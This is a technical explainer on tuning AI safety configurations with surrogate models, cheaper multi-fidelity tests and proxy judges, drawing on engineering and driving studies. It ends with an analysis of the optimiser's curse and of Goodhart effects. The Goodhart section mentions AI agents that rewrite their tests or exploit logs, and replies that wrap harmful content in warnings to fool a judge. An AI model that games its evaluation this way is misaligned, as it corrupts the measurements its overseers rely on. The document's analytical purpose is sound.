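A surrogate that fits its training data closely can still predict poorly on other designs. On the gas filter problem, Bliek and colleagues trained several models on the results of random search and tested them on the best designs that any method had found. The piecewise linear model reproduced its training data almost perfectly but had an average error of 8.9 on the good designs, compared with 1.8 for ordinary linear regression and 0.7 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. MVRSM and IDONE both use the piecewise linear model on this problem and differ only in how much they explore, yet MVRSM did much better. Bliek and colleagues conclude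 that exploration matters more than model accuracy, but the most direct evidence for this is the comparison between MVRSM and IDONE, which covers only one pair of algorithms on one problem.

### Rules of thumb for time and budget

An algorithm that takes a minute to choose each design is poorly suited to a simulation that takes a second. Bliek and colleagues had recorded how long each algorithm took to choose each design, so they could calculate what would have happened with faster or slower simulations. The real evaluations took 2 to 60 seconds, and the hypothetical ones ranged from 0.12 milliseconds to 36 hours. The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict which algorithm would find the best design within a given time, and read six rules from it.

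| Time per evaluation | Problem or time budget | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds at most | About one second in total | Bayesian optimisation, with random search close behind |
| Tens of milliseconds at most | Several seconds or more in total | Random search |
| Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Ten continuous settings | Bayesian optimisation, with SMAC and HyperOpt close behind |
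| Longer | Ten continuous settings | SMAC |
| Longer | Many categorical settings, with a fluid-dynamics simulation | Bayesian optimisation |
| Longer | Many categorical settings, no fluid-dynamics simulation | Random search, with HyperOpt and MVRSM close behind |

The last rule also covers budgets too short for a surrogate to learn much, where random search won even when evaluations were expensive. SMAC and HyperOpt did beat random search on the benchmark's hyperparameter problem, but those searches ran to the end.

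The rules are weak evidence about which algorithm to use on a new problem. The tree picked the right algorithm for 71 per cent of the test cases, and that figure is probably too high, because Bliek and colleagues trained ten trees and kept the one with the best test result. The last two rules rest on one problem each, one on the gas filter and the other on the hyperparameter search.

Rodriguez, Bosman and Alderliesten, in *Balancing Between Time Budgets and Costs in Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms*, ran a similar analysis on 55 artificial problems with two goals each. They tested an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps a population of designs, combines and alters them to produce offspring, and retains the better ones. They ran it alone as a baseline and with each of four surrogates, then added hypothetical simulation times. On their hardware, surrogates were worth using when an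 evaluation took longer than about 0.4 seconds. Gaussian processes and other complex surrogates were mostly best when the budget allowed up to several hundred evaluations. With several thousand, simple surrogates often did better, including one that copies the score of the nearest tested design.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a real problem from cervical cancer radiotherapy, in which a simulation deforms the organs in one scan of a patient to match another. The pattern looked similar across seven patients, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A different evolutionary algorithm, without a surrogate, did best over much of the middle range of budgets.

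Almost every direct safety evaluation takes far longer than 0.4 seconds, so the time needed to run a surrogate is no reason to avoid using one. The number of direct evaluations a developer can run is a much tighter limit.

### How accurate the surrogate must be

If a surrogate underrates a good design, the search may discard that design without testing it, while overrating a bad one may waste a direct evaluation. *Comparative study of regression vs pairwise models for surrogate-based heuristic optimisation* (Naharro, Toharia and colleagues, 2024) compared surrogates that predict a score with surrogates that predict only which of two designs is better. It found that the success of the search depended on the surrogate's accuracy, the direction of its errors and how the algorithm used its predictions.

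Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, isolated the effect of accuracy by building an artificial surrogate. To compare two designs, it looks up their true scores and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 1.0 it is always right, and at 0.5 it is no better than chance. They tested three ways of using this surrogate in an evolutionary algorithm, and compared them against an algorithm with no surrogate. The tests covered six standard functions with 10 or 30 variables. They ran each search 21 times, with up to 2,000 direct evaluations per run, not counting the surrogate's look-ups.

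- *Pre-selection* compares each offspring with its parent. If the surrogate rates the offspring higher, the algorithm evaluates it directly, and the offspring replaces the parent only if the direct result is better.
- The *individual-based* strategy uses the surrogate to rank parents and offspring together, then directly evaluates a number of top-ranked designs equal to half the population. The next generation can include designs with only a predicted rank.
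- The *generation-based* strategy lets the population evolve for 30 generations on the surrogate alone, then directly evaluates the one design that the surrogate ranks best.

At an accuracy of 0.5, pre-selection performed about as well as using no surrogate. The offspring to evaluate were in effect chosen at random, but every design that entered the population had been evaluated directly. A wrong approval therefore wasted one evaluation and did not misdirect the rest of the search. Pre-selection improved steadily as accuracy rose.

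The generation-based strategy was much more sensitive to a bad surrogate. With 30 settings and an accuracy of 0.5, it did worse than the algorithm without a surrogate on five of the six functions, because errors accumulated over 30 generations before a direct evaluation could correct them. Its results improved markedly once accuracy reached 0.6 and changed little above 0.8. The individual-based strategy was the safest of the three at very low accuracy, and its results levelled off at about 0.7. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the individual-based strategy up to an accuracy of 0.56, the generation-based strategy from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection only for a perfect surrogate. The switching point between the first two varied between functions, and on some functions they did not differ significantly near it.

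These accuracies roughly correspond to values of the correlation ρ used for screening. If true and proxy scores are jointly normal, a proxy orders a random pair of candidates correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 0.57 then corresponds to ρ of about 0.22, 0.6 to about 0.31, and 0.8 to about 0.81. The threshold for a useful surrogate therefore looks very low, in line with the finding that a judge with ρ = 0.3 improves screening.

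However, Hanawa and colleagues assumed that accuracy stays constant and that errors are spread evenly over all designs. Their artificial surrogate also draws a new random error for each comparison, so a bad design that wins once by luck will probably lose later. A real surrogate can overrate the same design every time, and selection would then favour that design over all 30 generations. Real surrogates are less accurate in regions with few tested designs, which is where a search for improvements often leads. An accuracy of 0.6 measured on ordinary candidates may therefore not be enough for a long search that relies only on the surrogate.

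The study also did not test accuracies below 0.5. The judge with a correlation of ρ = −0.3 in the screening example corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.4. At that accuracy, pre-selection would discard better offspring more often than worse ones.

### Fluid dynamics and failed simulations

On real simulations with a large enough budget, surrogates often improve results substantially. *Performance Comparison of Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms on Computational Fluid Dynamics Problems* (Kůdela and Dobrovský, 2024) tested eleven surrogate methods on the pipe and gas-filter problems, with 1,000 evaluations of about 30 seconds each and 24 runs per method. On average, all eleven did better than random search, with 7 to 11 per cent lower energy loss for the pipe and 3 to 17 per cent lower scores for the gas filter (lower is better).

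Choosing among the methods in advance would have been hard. LSADE ranked first on the pipe and eighth on the gas filter, although its final gap to the leader there was not statistically significant. Only two of the eleven methods had previously been tested on real-world problems, and those problems took little computation to evaluate.

Simulations also fail, so a surrogate needs some way to handle missing results. Rasines and Verstraete, in *On the Challenges of Surrogate-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation*, searched for aircraft wing sections that give more lift for a given drag and reach a higher speed before drag rises sharply. Evaluating one design with their accurate solver took more than an hour on a 32-core machine, so a search of 350 designs could take two weeks. About 96 per cent of the initial random designs failed to produce a complete result.

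Giving each failed design a bad score steers the search away from it, but Rasines and Verstraete found that the invented scores also distort the surrogate by lowering its predictions for good designs nearby. With a faster, less accurate solver, the best of their six strategies recovered 80 per cent of the best-known trade-off between the two goals, and the worst recovered 47 per cent. Simply ignoring failures worked almost as well as the best strategy with that solver. With the accurate solver, ignoring failures recovered only 43 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a search that began with geometrically valid shapes.

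A developer faces a similar choice when an agent's test run crashes or reaches its time limit. If the crash is itself a safety problem, it belongs in the score. Otherwise the developer can repeat the run or model the chance of failure separately. Recording such a run as unsafe could steer the surrogate away from a whole group of good configurations because of a software fault.

### Recent benchmarks

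In *BOCoDe*, Yu, Hatterer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of 31 algorithms on 307 problems, 159 of them from engineering. They gave each algorithm 250 evaluations after its initial sample and repeated each search 25 times. They did not include random search.

Performance on artificial problems often did not predict performance on engineering problems. For problems with one goal and no constraints, a version of Bayesian optimisation designed for many settings ranked near the bottom on artificial functions but first on engineering problems. However, results on these engineering problems were so close that no method was significantly better than the others. Rankings differed less between artificial and engineering problems when there were constraints or several goals.

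The four main methods for constrained problems found at least one valid design in 94 to 100 per cent of runs on artificial functions, but in 51 to 91 per cent of runs on engineering problems. AI developers also face constraints whenever they look for the most useful configuration that stays below a limit on harmful replies.

More elaborate surrogates have not brought consistent gains. Yu and colleagues found that Gaussian processes were still in the leading group on engineering problems, tied with one recent neural network for tabular data and ahead of another. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for problems with many continuous settings, found no compelling evidence that more complex surrogates help. An algorithm with no surrogate can also come fairly close to the best surrogate methods. In *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026), the best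 surrogate method scored 0.985 on three engineering problems and a standard evolutionary algorithm scored 0.849 (higher is better).

Noise can remove the benefit of a surrogate. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) added a neural surrogate to a local search method on a noisy simulation and found no improvement. In a larger version of the problem with 16 settings, the surrogate helped in 37 of 90 paired runs, and the median difference was zero. The search had barely used the surrogate, because noise made the underlying method stop before it had collected enough data to fit a good one. Random search found solutions about 2 per cent better than those from the local search on the smaller problem and 1 per cent better on the larger one.

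### What carries over to tuning AI systems

The loop suits a developer adjusting a few numerical settings, such as filter thresholds or the shares of different data in a training mix. The hyperparameter problem is the engineering benchmark closest to this case, because each evaluation trains and tests a model. SMAC and HyperOpt clearly beat random search on it, but only after 300 random evaluations.

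Budgets on that scale are too large for expensive safety tests. The 250 evaluations that Yu and colleagues allowed would cost the developer in the running example $500,000, and the 1,000 in the fluid-dynamics comparison would cost $2 million. If the developer spent the first 20 of the 30 affordable tests on random configurations, as Bliek and colleagues did on their ten-setting problems, the surrogate could guide only the remaining ten. That may be enough for one or two settings, but for ten or more, the published results give little reason to expect the surrogate to do much better than random search.

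Safety evaluations are also noisier than most engineering simulations, which usually return the same result for the same design. In the running example, the sampling error of one direct evaluation is almost as large as the spread between configurations. A Gaussian process can account for this by adding the noise variance to the diagonal of *K*, so it doesn't treat each score as exact, but it then needs more tests to find the same pattern.

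The surrogates in these studies also assume a fixed list of settings with some measure of distance between their values. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.65 are close, but two system prompts that differ by one word may produce very different behavior. A developer could represent prompts as categories, which gives the surrogate no information about an untested prompt, or as numerical summaries of their text, which may miss the word that changes the behavior. A large model has far too many weights to treat them as settings in this way.

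Unlike a wind-farm simulator, a direct safety evaluation can also change during the search. Red-teamers learn from earlier attempts, and developers update the model underneath a filter, so a direct result from last month may no longer describe the current system. A surrogate fitted to old and new results together would attribute this change to the settings.

The engineering results are also a poor guide to how a fixed judge will behave. In the standard loop, engineers directly evaluate each design the surrogate recommends and refit the surrogate with the result. If the surrogate overrated the design, refitting corrects the error. A developer who trains a judge once on human verdicts and then searches for configurations it rates highly gets no such correction.

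## Reduced tests and cheaper simulators as stand-ins

Unlike a surrogate, a simplified version of the test runs the candidate, but on fewer tasks, for less time or in a cruder simulator. Each result therefore adds new information about that candidate. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation* combines the simplified and full tests in a single search. It fits one model to both sets of results and, at each step, chooses the next candidate and which test to run on it.

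### A search that also chooses the test

The joint model is a Gaussian process that treats the test as one more input. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, use a model in which the covariance between two results is a product:

*k*((*x*, *l*), (*x*′, *l*′)) = *k*_input(*x*, *x*′) × *k*_test(*l*, *l*′)

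Here *x* is the candidate and *l* is the test. The first factor shrinks as two candidates become less alike, and the second describes how closely the tests agree. The search estimates both from the results it has so far.

In the filter example, after two full tests, the model predicted a score of 83.8 for a threshold of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 scores 88 on a short version of the test that costs a tenth as much. Suppose also that both tests have the same average and spread, and no noise. If the correlation between the tests is 0.9, the prediction for the full test rises to 87.5 and its standard deviation falls to 2.1. If the correlation is 0.5, the prediction rises only to 85.9 and the standard deviation falls only to 3.6.

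To choose the next step, one common rule gives every pair of candidate and test the value

expected improvement on the full test × correlation of this test's result with the full result ÷ price relative to the full test

The full test has a correlation and a relative price of 1, so before the short test is run, its value at 0.8 equals the expected improvement there, 0.73. Given the two earlier results, the correlation between the short and full results at 0.8 is about 0.85. The short test has a relative price of 0.1, so its value is 0.73 × 0.85 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.2, and the search runs it first. Repeating it at 0.8 would then add nothing, so its value there drops to zero.

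The expected improvement is the same for both tests of a candidate, so this rule selects the cheap test whenever its correlation with the full test exceeds its price as a fraction of the full test's. A test that costs a two-hundredth as much, like the judge in the running example, would need a correlation of only 0.005. Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, warn that a naive rule samples very cheap sources so often that the search can settle on the candidate that scores best on those sources instead of the one that scores best on the full test. Some researchers avoid this by entering false prices, such as 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for sources that cost 1,000, 50 and 1. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues instead use cheap results only to explore and full results only to home in on the best candidates, and they exclude badly biased sources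 from the start.

### How accurate and cheap the reduced test must be

In *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry*, Judge, Mroz and colleagues (2024) added a cheap test to the search on two synthetic and two chemical problems. It helped on only two of the four, though they had expected it at worst to make no difference. They then varied the cheap test's correlation with the full test and its cost on the synthetic problems, where they had made the cheap test by adding random noise to the exact score. Using both tests beat using the full test alone in only four combinations of correlation and cost on one problem and three on the other. They conclude that the cheap test consistently helps only when its correlation with the full test is above 0.9 and it costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much.

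The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Judge and colleagues ran each combination five times and compared the average with a fixed figure for the full test alone. On one problem, that figure, 48.1 units of budget, is identical to the result of a single run reported elsewhere in the paper. If it does come from one run, a lucky or unlucky run would have shifted every comparison on that problem.

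Sabanza-Gil and colleagues repeated each search 20 times. They measured how much of the budget adding the cheap test saved in reaching 90 per cent of the improvement achieved with the full test alone. Their measure of agreement, *R*², is the square of the correlation. They tried two selection rules, and the table shows the larger saving.

| Problem | Relative price of the cheap test | *R*² | Budget saved |
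|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Branin function (two settings) | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 53% |
| Park function (four settings) | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 33% |
| Polarizability, with a worse cheap test | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% |
| Branin, with a worse cheap test | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −7% |
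| Park, with a worse cheap test | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −11% |

The other selection rule scored −100 per cent with the worse cheap test for polarizability, meaning that the search missed its target. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend using a cheap test when it costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one and its *R*² is above about 0.8. That *R*² corresponds to a correlation of 0.89, so the two chemistry studies nearly agree. The saving also depends on the target score at which the search stops. On the synthetic functions, the cheap test lost its advantage when the target was very easy to reach or was the best score the ordinary search ever reached.

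Both studies used the same 608 porous materials. Judge and colleagues counted each fast simulation as 0.2 of a slow one and found no benefit in the run they show. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues based the ratio on computing times, 15 minutes against 230 (about 0.07), and saved two-thirds of the budget. The correlations between fast and slow simulations were almost the same in both studies, so the ratio may explain the different results, although the selection rules and the number of runs also differed.

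Work from 2026 mostly confirms that the cost of the cheaper test matters. In *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the advantage of using the cheaper test on the Park function shrank substantially as its cost rose from a fiftieth to half that of the full test. *MF-SCBO* (2026) shows that counting only full tests can make a method look better than it is. On test functions with 40 and 100 settings, its progress looked good per full test but weaker per unit of total cost, which includes the cheaper tests. The selection rule also matters. In *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026), two of three multi-fidelity rules progressed about as fast as using the full test alone on a version of the Branin function, while the third did far better.

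### Why search needs a better proxy than estimation

If a proxy costs a tenth as much as the full test, it breaks even at a correlation of about 0.57 when used to estimate one configuration's failure rate. When used to search among configurations, it needs a correlation of about 0.9, partly because the search has to learn how the two tests are related while spending the budget. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues put a tenth of the budget into initial tests and split it equally between cheap and full ones. With a budget worth 30 full tests, as in the running example, the initial tests would include only one or two full ones. Even if a developer ran both tests on five candidates and measured a correlation of 0.9, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99.

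A developer can't easily check in advance whether a stand-in meets the threshold. The *R*² values in the table come from scoring 100 candidates on both the stand-in and the full test, which is twice as many full tests as the synthetic searches were allowed. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating *R*² from the initial sample or from earlier experiments.

Estimation also uses the cheap scores only for an average, and the directly graded sample removes their bias. A search has to tell the best candidates apart, which is harder because their true scores lie close together while the cheap test's errors are as large as for other candidates. If the cheap and true scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.65 among the tenth with the highest true scores.

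Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, show that a high overall correlation can be badly misleading. They ranked candidates by the proxy score alone and ran the full test on those at the top. For the porous materials, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.998, yet the best material found this way had a selectivity 4.52 below the true best. Only two of the 608 materials come within 1 per cent of the best, so a small error at the top of the ranking can lead to a much worse choice. For polarizability, where *R*² was also about 0.99, the same screen found a molecule close to the best because the two tests agreed on nearly all the top candidates.

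A better model can reduce some of this damage. Lee and colleagues trained one neural network on the plentiful cheap results and a second to correct it using the few full results. On the porous materials, the best version reduced the shortfall to 0.41. A standard joint Gaussian process ended 6.55 short, worse than the simple screen. In 126 artificial variations of the polarizability problem, the networks' lead over the standard Gaussian process grew as the two tests' top-ten lists differed more, but hardly changed with *R*². Some of the lead does not come from the cheap test, since the best network also won on a problem where *R*² was 0.02. The Gaussian process won clearly on the smooth Branin function, which has only two settings.

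Lee and colleagues' poor result with the Gaussian process on the porous materials conflicts with that of Sabanza-Gil and colleagues, who came close to the best material using a joint Gaussian process from the same software library. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues fixed in advance when to run the full test, whereas Sabanza-Gil and colleagues used a search algorithm that selected each test as it went. The study by Lee and colleagues is therefore better evidence about which model to fit than about when to run the full test. It also gives a reason to doubt any threshold based on overall correlation.

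### Driving tests with and without the loop

Developers of self-driving cars face this choice for an AI system whose failures can kill. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied three publicly available neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In the faster, offline test, the network processes a recorded sequence of images, and the score is the average gap between its steering angle and the correct one. In the slower, online test, the network drives in a physics-based simulator, where each steering command moves the car and so changes the next image. This test checks whether the car breaks a safety requirement. Simulating more than 700 scenarios took about 350 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

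Every large offline error led to a severe safety violation in the simulator, but many violations also came from networks with small offline errors. Offline results were therefore useful for rejecting networks, but not for deciding which ones to trust. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the earlier conference version, explains that the offline test is too optimistic because errors can't accumulate in it.

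Steering errors can accumulate on the road. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles has its front wheels pointed one degree too far left, and nothing corrects the error, it is 1.3 metres off course after 20 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. In an offline test, the same fault counts only as an average error of one degree, because the next recorded image shows the road from the correct position however badly the network has just steered. A network that alternates between one degree left and one degree right gets the same offline score, but on the road its errors nearly cancel. Once a car has drifted, the network also has to steer from views near the edge of the lane, which are rare in recordings of careful driving.

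Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as particular roads or weather, in which the two tests agree reliably enough for a developer to skip the simulation. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71 per cent, so even in the best case the tests would disagree about three times in ten. They conclude that offline results can't reduce the amount of online testing needed in practice. That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who has to certify one network in many scenarios. A developer choosing among many networks could still run fewer simulations by discarding those with large offline errors, if the pattern in these three networks holds more widely.

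Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the study and added a physical, radio-controlled car. They found that offline failures matched those of the whole system, both in simulation and on the physical car, if the comparison used the stretch just before the failure, similar-looking images and accurate labels. This partly contradicts Ul Haq and colleagues. An average over a long drive can hide a few seconds of bad steering that looking only at those seconds would reveal. But to know which seconds to examine, a developer first needs a drive that failed. The finding is therefore most useful for checking whether a new version repeats a known failure, and less useful for finding unknown ones.

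A surrogate can also save simulations by choosing which scenarios to run, while the simulator still decides the result. Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*, apply this approach to several engineering designs and an automated driving system. They fit a Gaussian process to each safety requirement. If the surrogate predicts μ with standard deviation σ, and the scenario is safe when the result stays below a limit *t*, the probability that it is safe is

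*p* = Φ((*t* − μ)/σ)

One existing rule selects scenarios with a high *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks where safe and unsafe outcomes are equally likely, so it maps the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Nikova and colleagues prefer rules that select more scenarios from inside the safe region, because engineers often want many workable designs to choose from. Their new rules generally did at least as well as existing ones. A developer looking for dangerous behaviour would have more use for scenarios at the boundary and on the unsafe side.

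AI agents have the same feedback loop. When an agent edits files or sends commands, the consequences become its next input, so a test that grades each step against a recorded transcript is an offline test. Such a test can catch an obviously dangerous move, but it is likely to miss an agent that goes wrong through a series of small mistakes that each look acceptable.

### Less data, smaller models and shorter benchmarks

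Developers who tune language models often save money by training on part of the data. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The search chose from more than 45,000 possible combinations of five settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, using only 30 trials, each trained on 10,000 examples instead of 100,000. The table gives the correlation between benchmark scores after training on a random part of the data and on all of it.

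| Share of the training data | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With a tenth of the data, *R*² is about 0.76 for mathematics and 0.89 for code, on either side of the 0.8 that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend. A more elaborate way of choosing the examples did not clearly improve the correlation. These figures probably overstate how well the short run separates good settings from one another, because they are ordinary rather than rank correlations and the search range included learning rates differing by a factor of up to 5,000. If the comparison covered that whole range, obviously bad settings would have raised the correlation.

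The search still found much better settings. LLaMA2-7B's score on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 41.5 per cent with the standard settings to 62.9 per cent. Random search with 30 trials reached 59.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from trying 30 settings rather than from the method of choosing them.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether settings found on one model work on another. They tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters separately, then trained each one with the others' settings. Both larger models did slightly better with the smallest model's settings than with their own, by 0.1 to 1.2 points on all four benchmarks. The researchers say that settings matched to a model's size tend to work best, but these results don't show that for the two larger models. If training cost grows in proportion to model size, tuning the smallest model instead of the largest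 would cost almost 80 per cent less.

Transferring settings to a different model family was much riskier. With settings from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LLaMA2-7B scored 32.7 per cent on school mathematics, well below its score with its standard settings. The Qwen model lost little with LLaMA2-7B's settings, dropping from 83.9 to 81.1 per cent.

All of these scores measure mathematics, code or conversation, not how often a model refuses dangerous requests or gives harmful replies. The correlations may not hold for safety scores. A run on a tenth of the data, at the same batch size and number of passes, makes a tenth as many updates to the model, so if fine-tuning gradually weakens a model's refusals, the short run would end before most of the damage appeared. A developer could check by fully training a few configurations and comparing their safety scores with those from the short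 runs.

Shortening the test is another way to save money, but it is harder to make worthwhile in a multi-fidelity search. Ndzomga's reduced agent benchmarks keep between 30 and 56 per cent of the tasks, so they cost at least three times the recommended limit, which is a tenth of the full benchmark's cost. They may still be good replacements for the full benchmark, but they are too expensive to serve as the cheap test alongside it.

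Reduced tests are even less reliable when failures are rare. The full test in the running example has 400 attacks, and configurations fail about 5 per cent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between configurations. A random subset of 40 attacks would produce about two failures per configuration. Its *R*² with the full test would be only about 0.24, even though it uses the same human graders and a sample of the same attacks. Reaching 0.8 would take about 232 attacks, at 58 per cent of the full price, so no random subset of this test can meet both recommended thresholds. A shorter test would have to use attacks that separate the configurations better than average, and the developer would need earlier full results to identify them.

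## What optimisation does to a proxy's errors

Picking the best of 30 configurations by noisy direct tests makes the winner look safer than it is, and a proxy's errors have the same effect. Write the proxy score as

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *e*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the true score and *e*(*x*) is the error. A candidate can reach the top through a high true score, a large positive error, or some of each.

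Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose three configurations have the same true score and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 points too high. With 30 configurations the excess is 2.04 points, and with 200 it is 2.75.

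Error matters less when the true scores are far apart. If three options are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it finds the best option 98 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced much lower ones (the 0.54 was originally 0.22) after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. Neighbouring configurations of one assistant usually have similar true scores, so the curse is strong in tuning.

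If true scores and errors are normal and independent, a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead is real. With ρ = 0.6, the top-scoring of 200 candidates on the proxy leads the average proxy score by 4.58 standard deviations of the true score, of which 1.65 are real and 2.93 are error. A developer who knows ρ can multiply the lead by ρ² to estimate how much of it is real. This correction leaves the ranking unchanged when the judge is equally noisy for every candidate. When the judge is noisier for one family of system prompts, the correction shrinks that family's scores more and may change the winner.

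### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The correction works only if the errors of the selected candidates resemble the errors the developer has measured. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy, and random noise is the whole problem in only one of them.

*Regressional Goodhart* is another name for the optimiser's curse. For example, a system prompt may score highest because the judge happened to pass several borderline replies. This affects every inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests it is the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning (here, multiplying by ρ²) corrects for it.

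*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those the developer checked the proxy on. For example, a judge may have learned from ordinary replies that warnings go with safety. A search over system prompts could then find one that produces replies with a working recipe for something dangerous surrounded by ten paragraphs of warnings, and the judge would rate those replies highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as what usually happens in training on a proxy, as strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

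Extremal effects can also occur when the measuring process changes at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that under-reads wind speeds above its design limit. A judge that reads only the first 2,000 tokens of a reply has a similar flaw. It may be accurate on short replies, but a search that favours long ones can push the harmful part past that limit.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when a developer acts on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose replies that open with an apology are usually refusals, and the judge has learned to reward apologies. Instructing the assistant to apologise first will then raise its score without making it refuse anything.

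*Adversarial Goodhart* requires someone else with different goals. A contractor paid according to the judge's score may learn which phrases it rewards and fill the training data with them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The AI system can also be the adversary if it can tamper with its own test. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the typical forms of reward hacking by agents.

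These kinds of error often occur together but need different remedies. More human verdicts on ordinary replies reduce noise but do little about an extremal error, because correcting that requires verdicts on the unusual replies the search has reached. The developer can detect a causal error only by making the change and testing the result directly. New labels help against an adversary only until the adversary learns how the judge has changed.

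### Why rare, large errors matter most

Two hypothetical judges show how much the result of optimisation depends on the distribution of a proxy's errors. The steady judge has normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.6 with the true score. The erratic judge scores 99 in 100 candidates exactly right and the other one far too high. Its large errors are unrelated to the true scores and vary so much in size that the largest determines which candidate ranks first. The table gives the average true score of the top-ranked candidate, in standard deviations above the mean.

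| Candidates compared | Steady judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 1.65 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.00 |

The erratic judge is better for small searches but useless for large ones, because a search over 1,000 candidates almost certainly includes one that it badly overrates. A small trial would probably miss the problem. If the developer directly tested 30 random candidates, there would be a 74 per cent chance that the judge overrated none of them and so appeared perfect.

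In this example the gain falls to zero, but it would turn negative if the overrated candidates were also bad, like the polite but dangerously helpful configurations in the screening example. If their true scores were two standard deviations below the mean, choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 200 would give an average result 1.36 standard deviations below the mean. With screening, about two of the 29 candidates sent to direct testing would be overrated on average, and the direct tests would expose them.

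El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep only the candidates with the highest proxy scores and ask how these candidates' true scores change as the cut-off rises. They give a general account in terms of *tails*, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. This probability falls very fast for normal distributions, more slowly for exponential ones, and more slowly still for power laws.

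| True scores | Errors | Effect of a rising cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True scores keep improving, while their correlation with the proxy falls very slowly towards zero |
| Bounded | Exponential | True scores improve, then level off |
| Bounded | Power law | True scores improve, then fall back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, with a sufficiently lighter tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top |
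| Power law | Power law, with a heavier tail | The correlation among survivors turns negative |

Among candidates that pass a cut-off, the relation between proxy score and true score depends on how far the proxy's errors overshoot the minimum needed to pass. With a cut-off of 10, a candidate with a true score of 1 needs an error of at least 9, while a candidate with a true score of 0 needs at least 10. If the density of the errors falls as *x*^(−3.5), errors above *x* average 1.67*x*, so the overshoot grows with the minimum, and the weaker candidate tends to have the higher proxy score if it passes. Exponential errors overshoot by the same amount on average for any minimum, so the proxy score is unrelated to the true score among candidates that pass. Normal errors overshoot by less when the minimum is higher, so the stronger candidate tends to have the higher proxy score.

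If errors are independent of true scores, choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score can't be worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher true score always makes it easier to come first. A worse result requires errors that depend on the true score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true score, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. As the cut-off rises, the average true score of the candidates above it falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) extends this work to errors that need not be independent.

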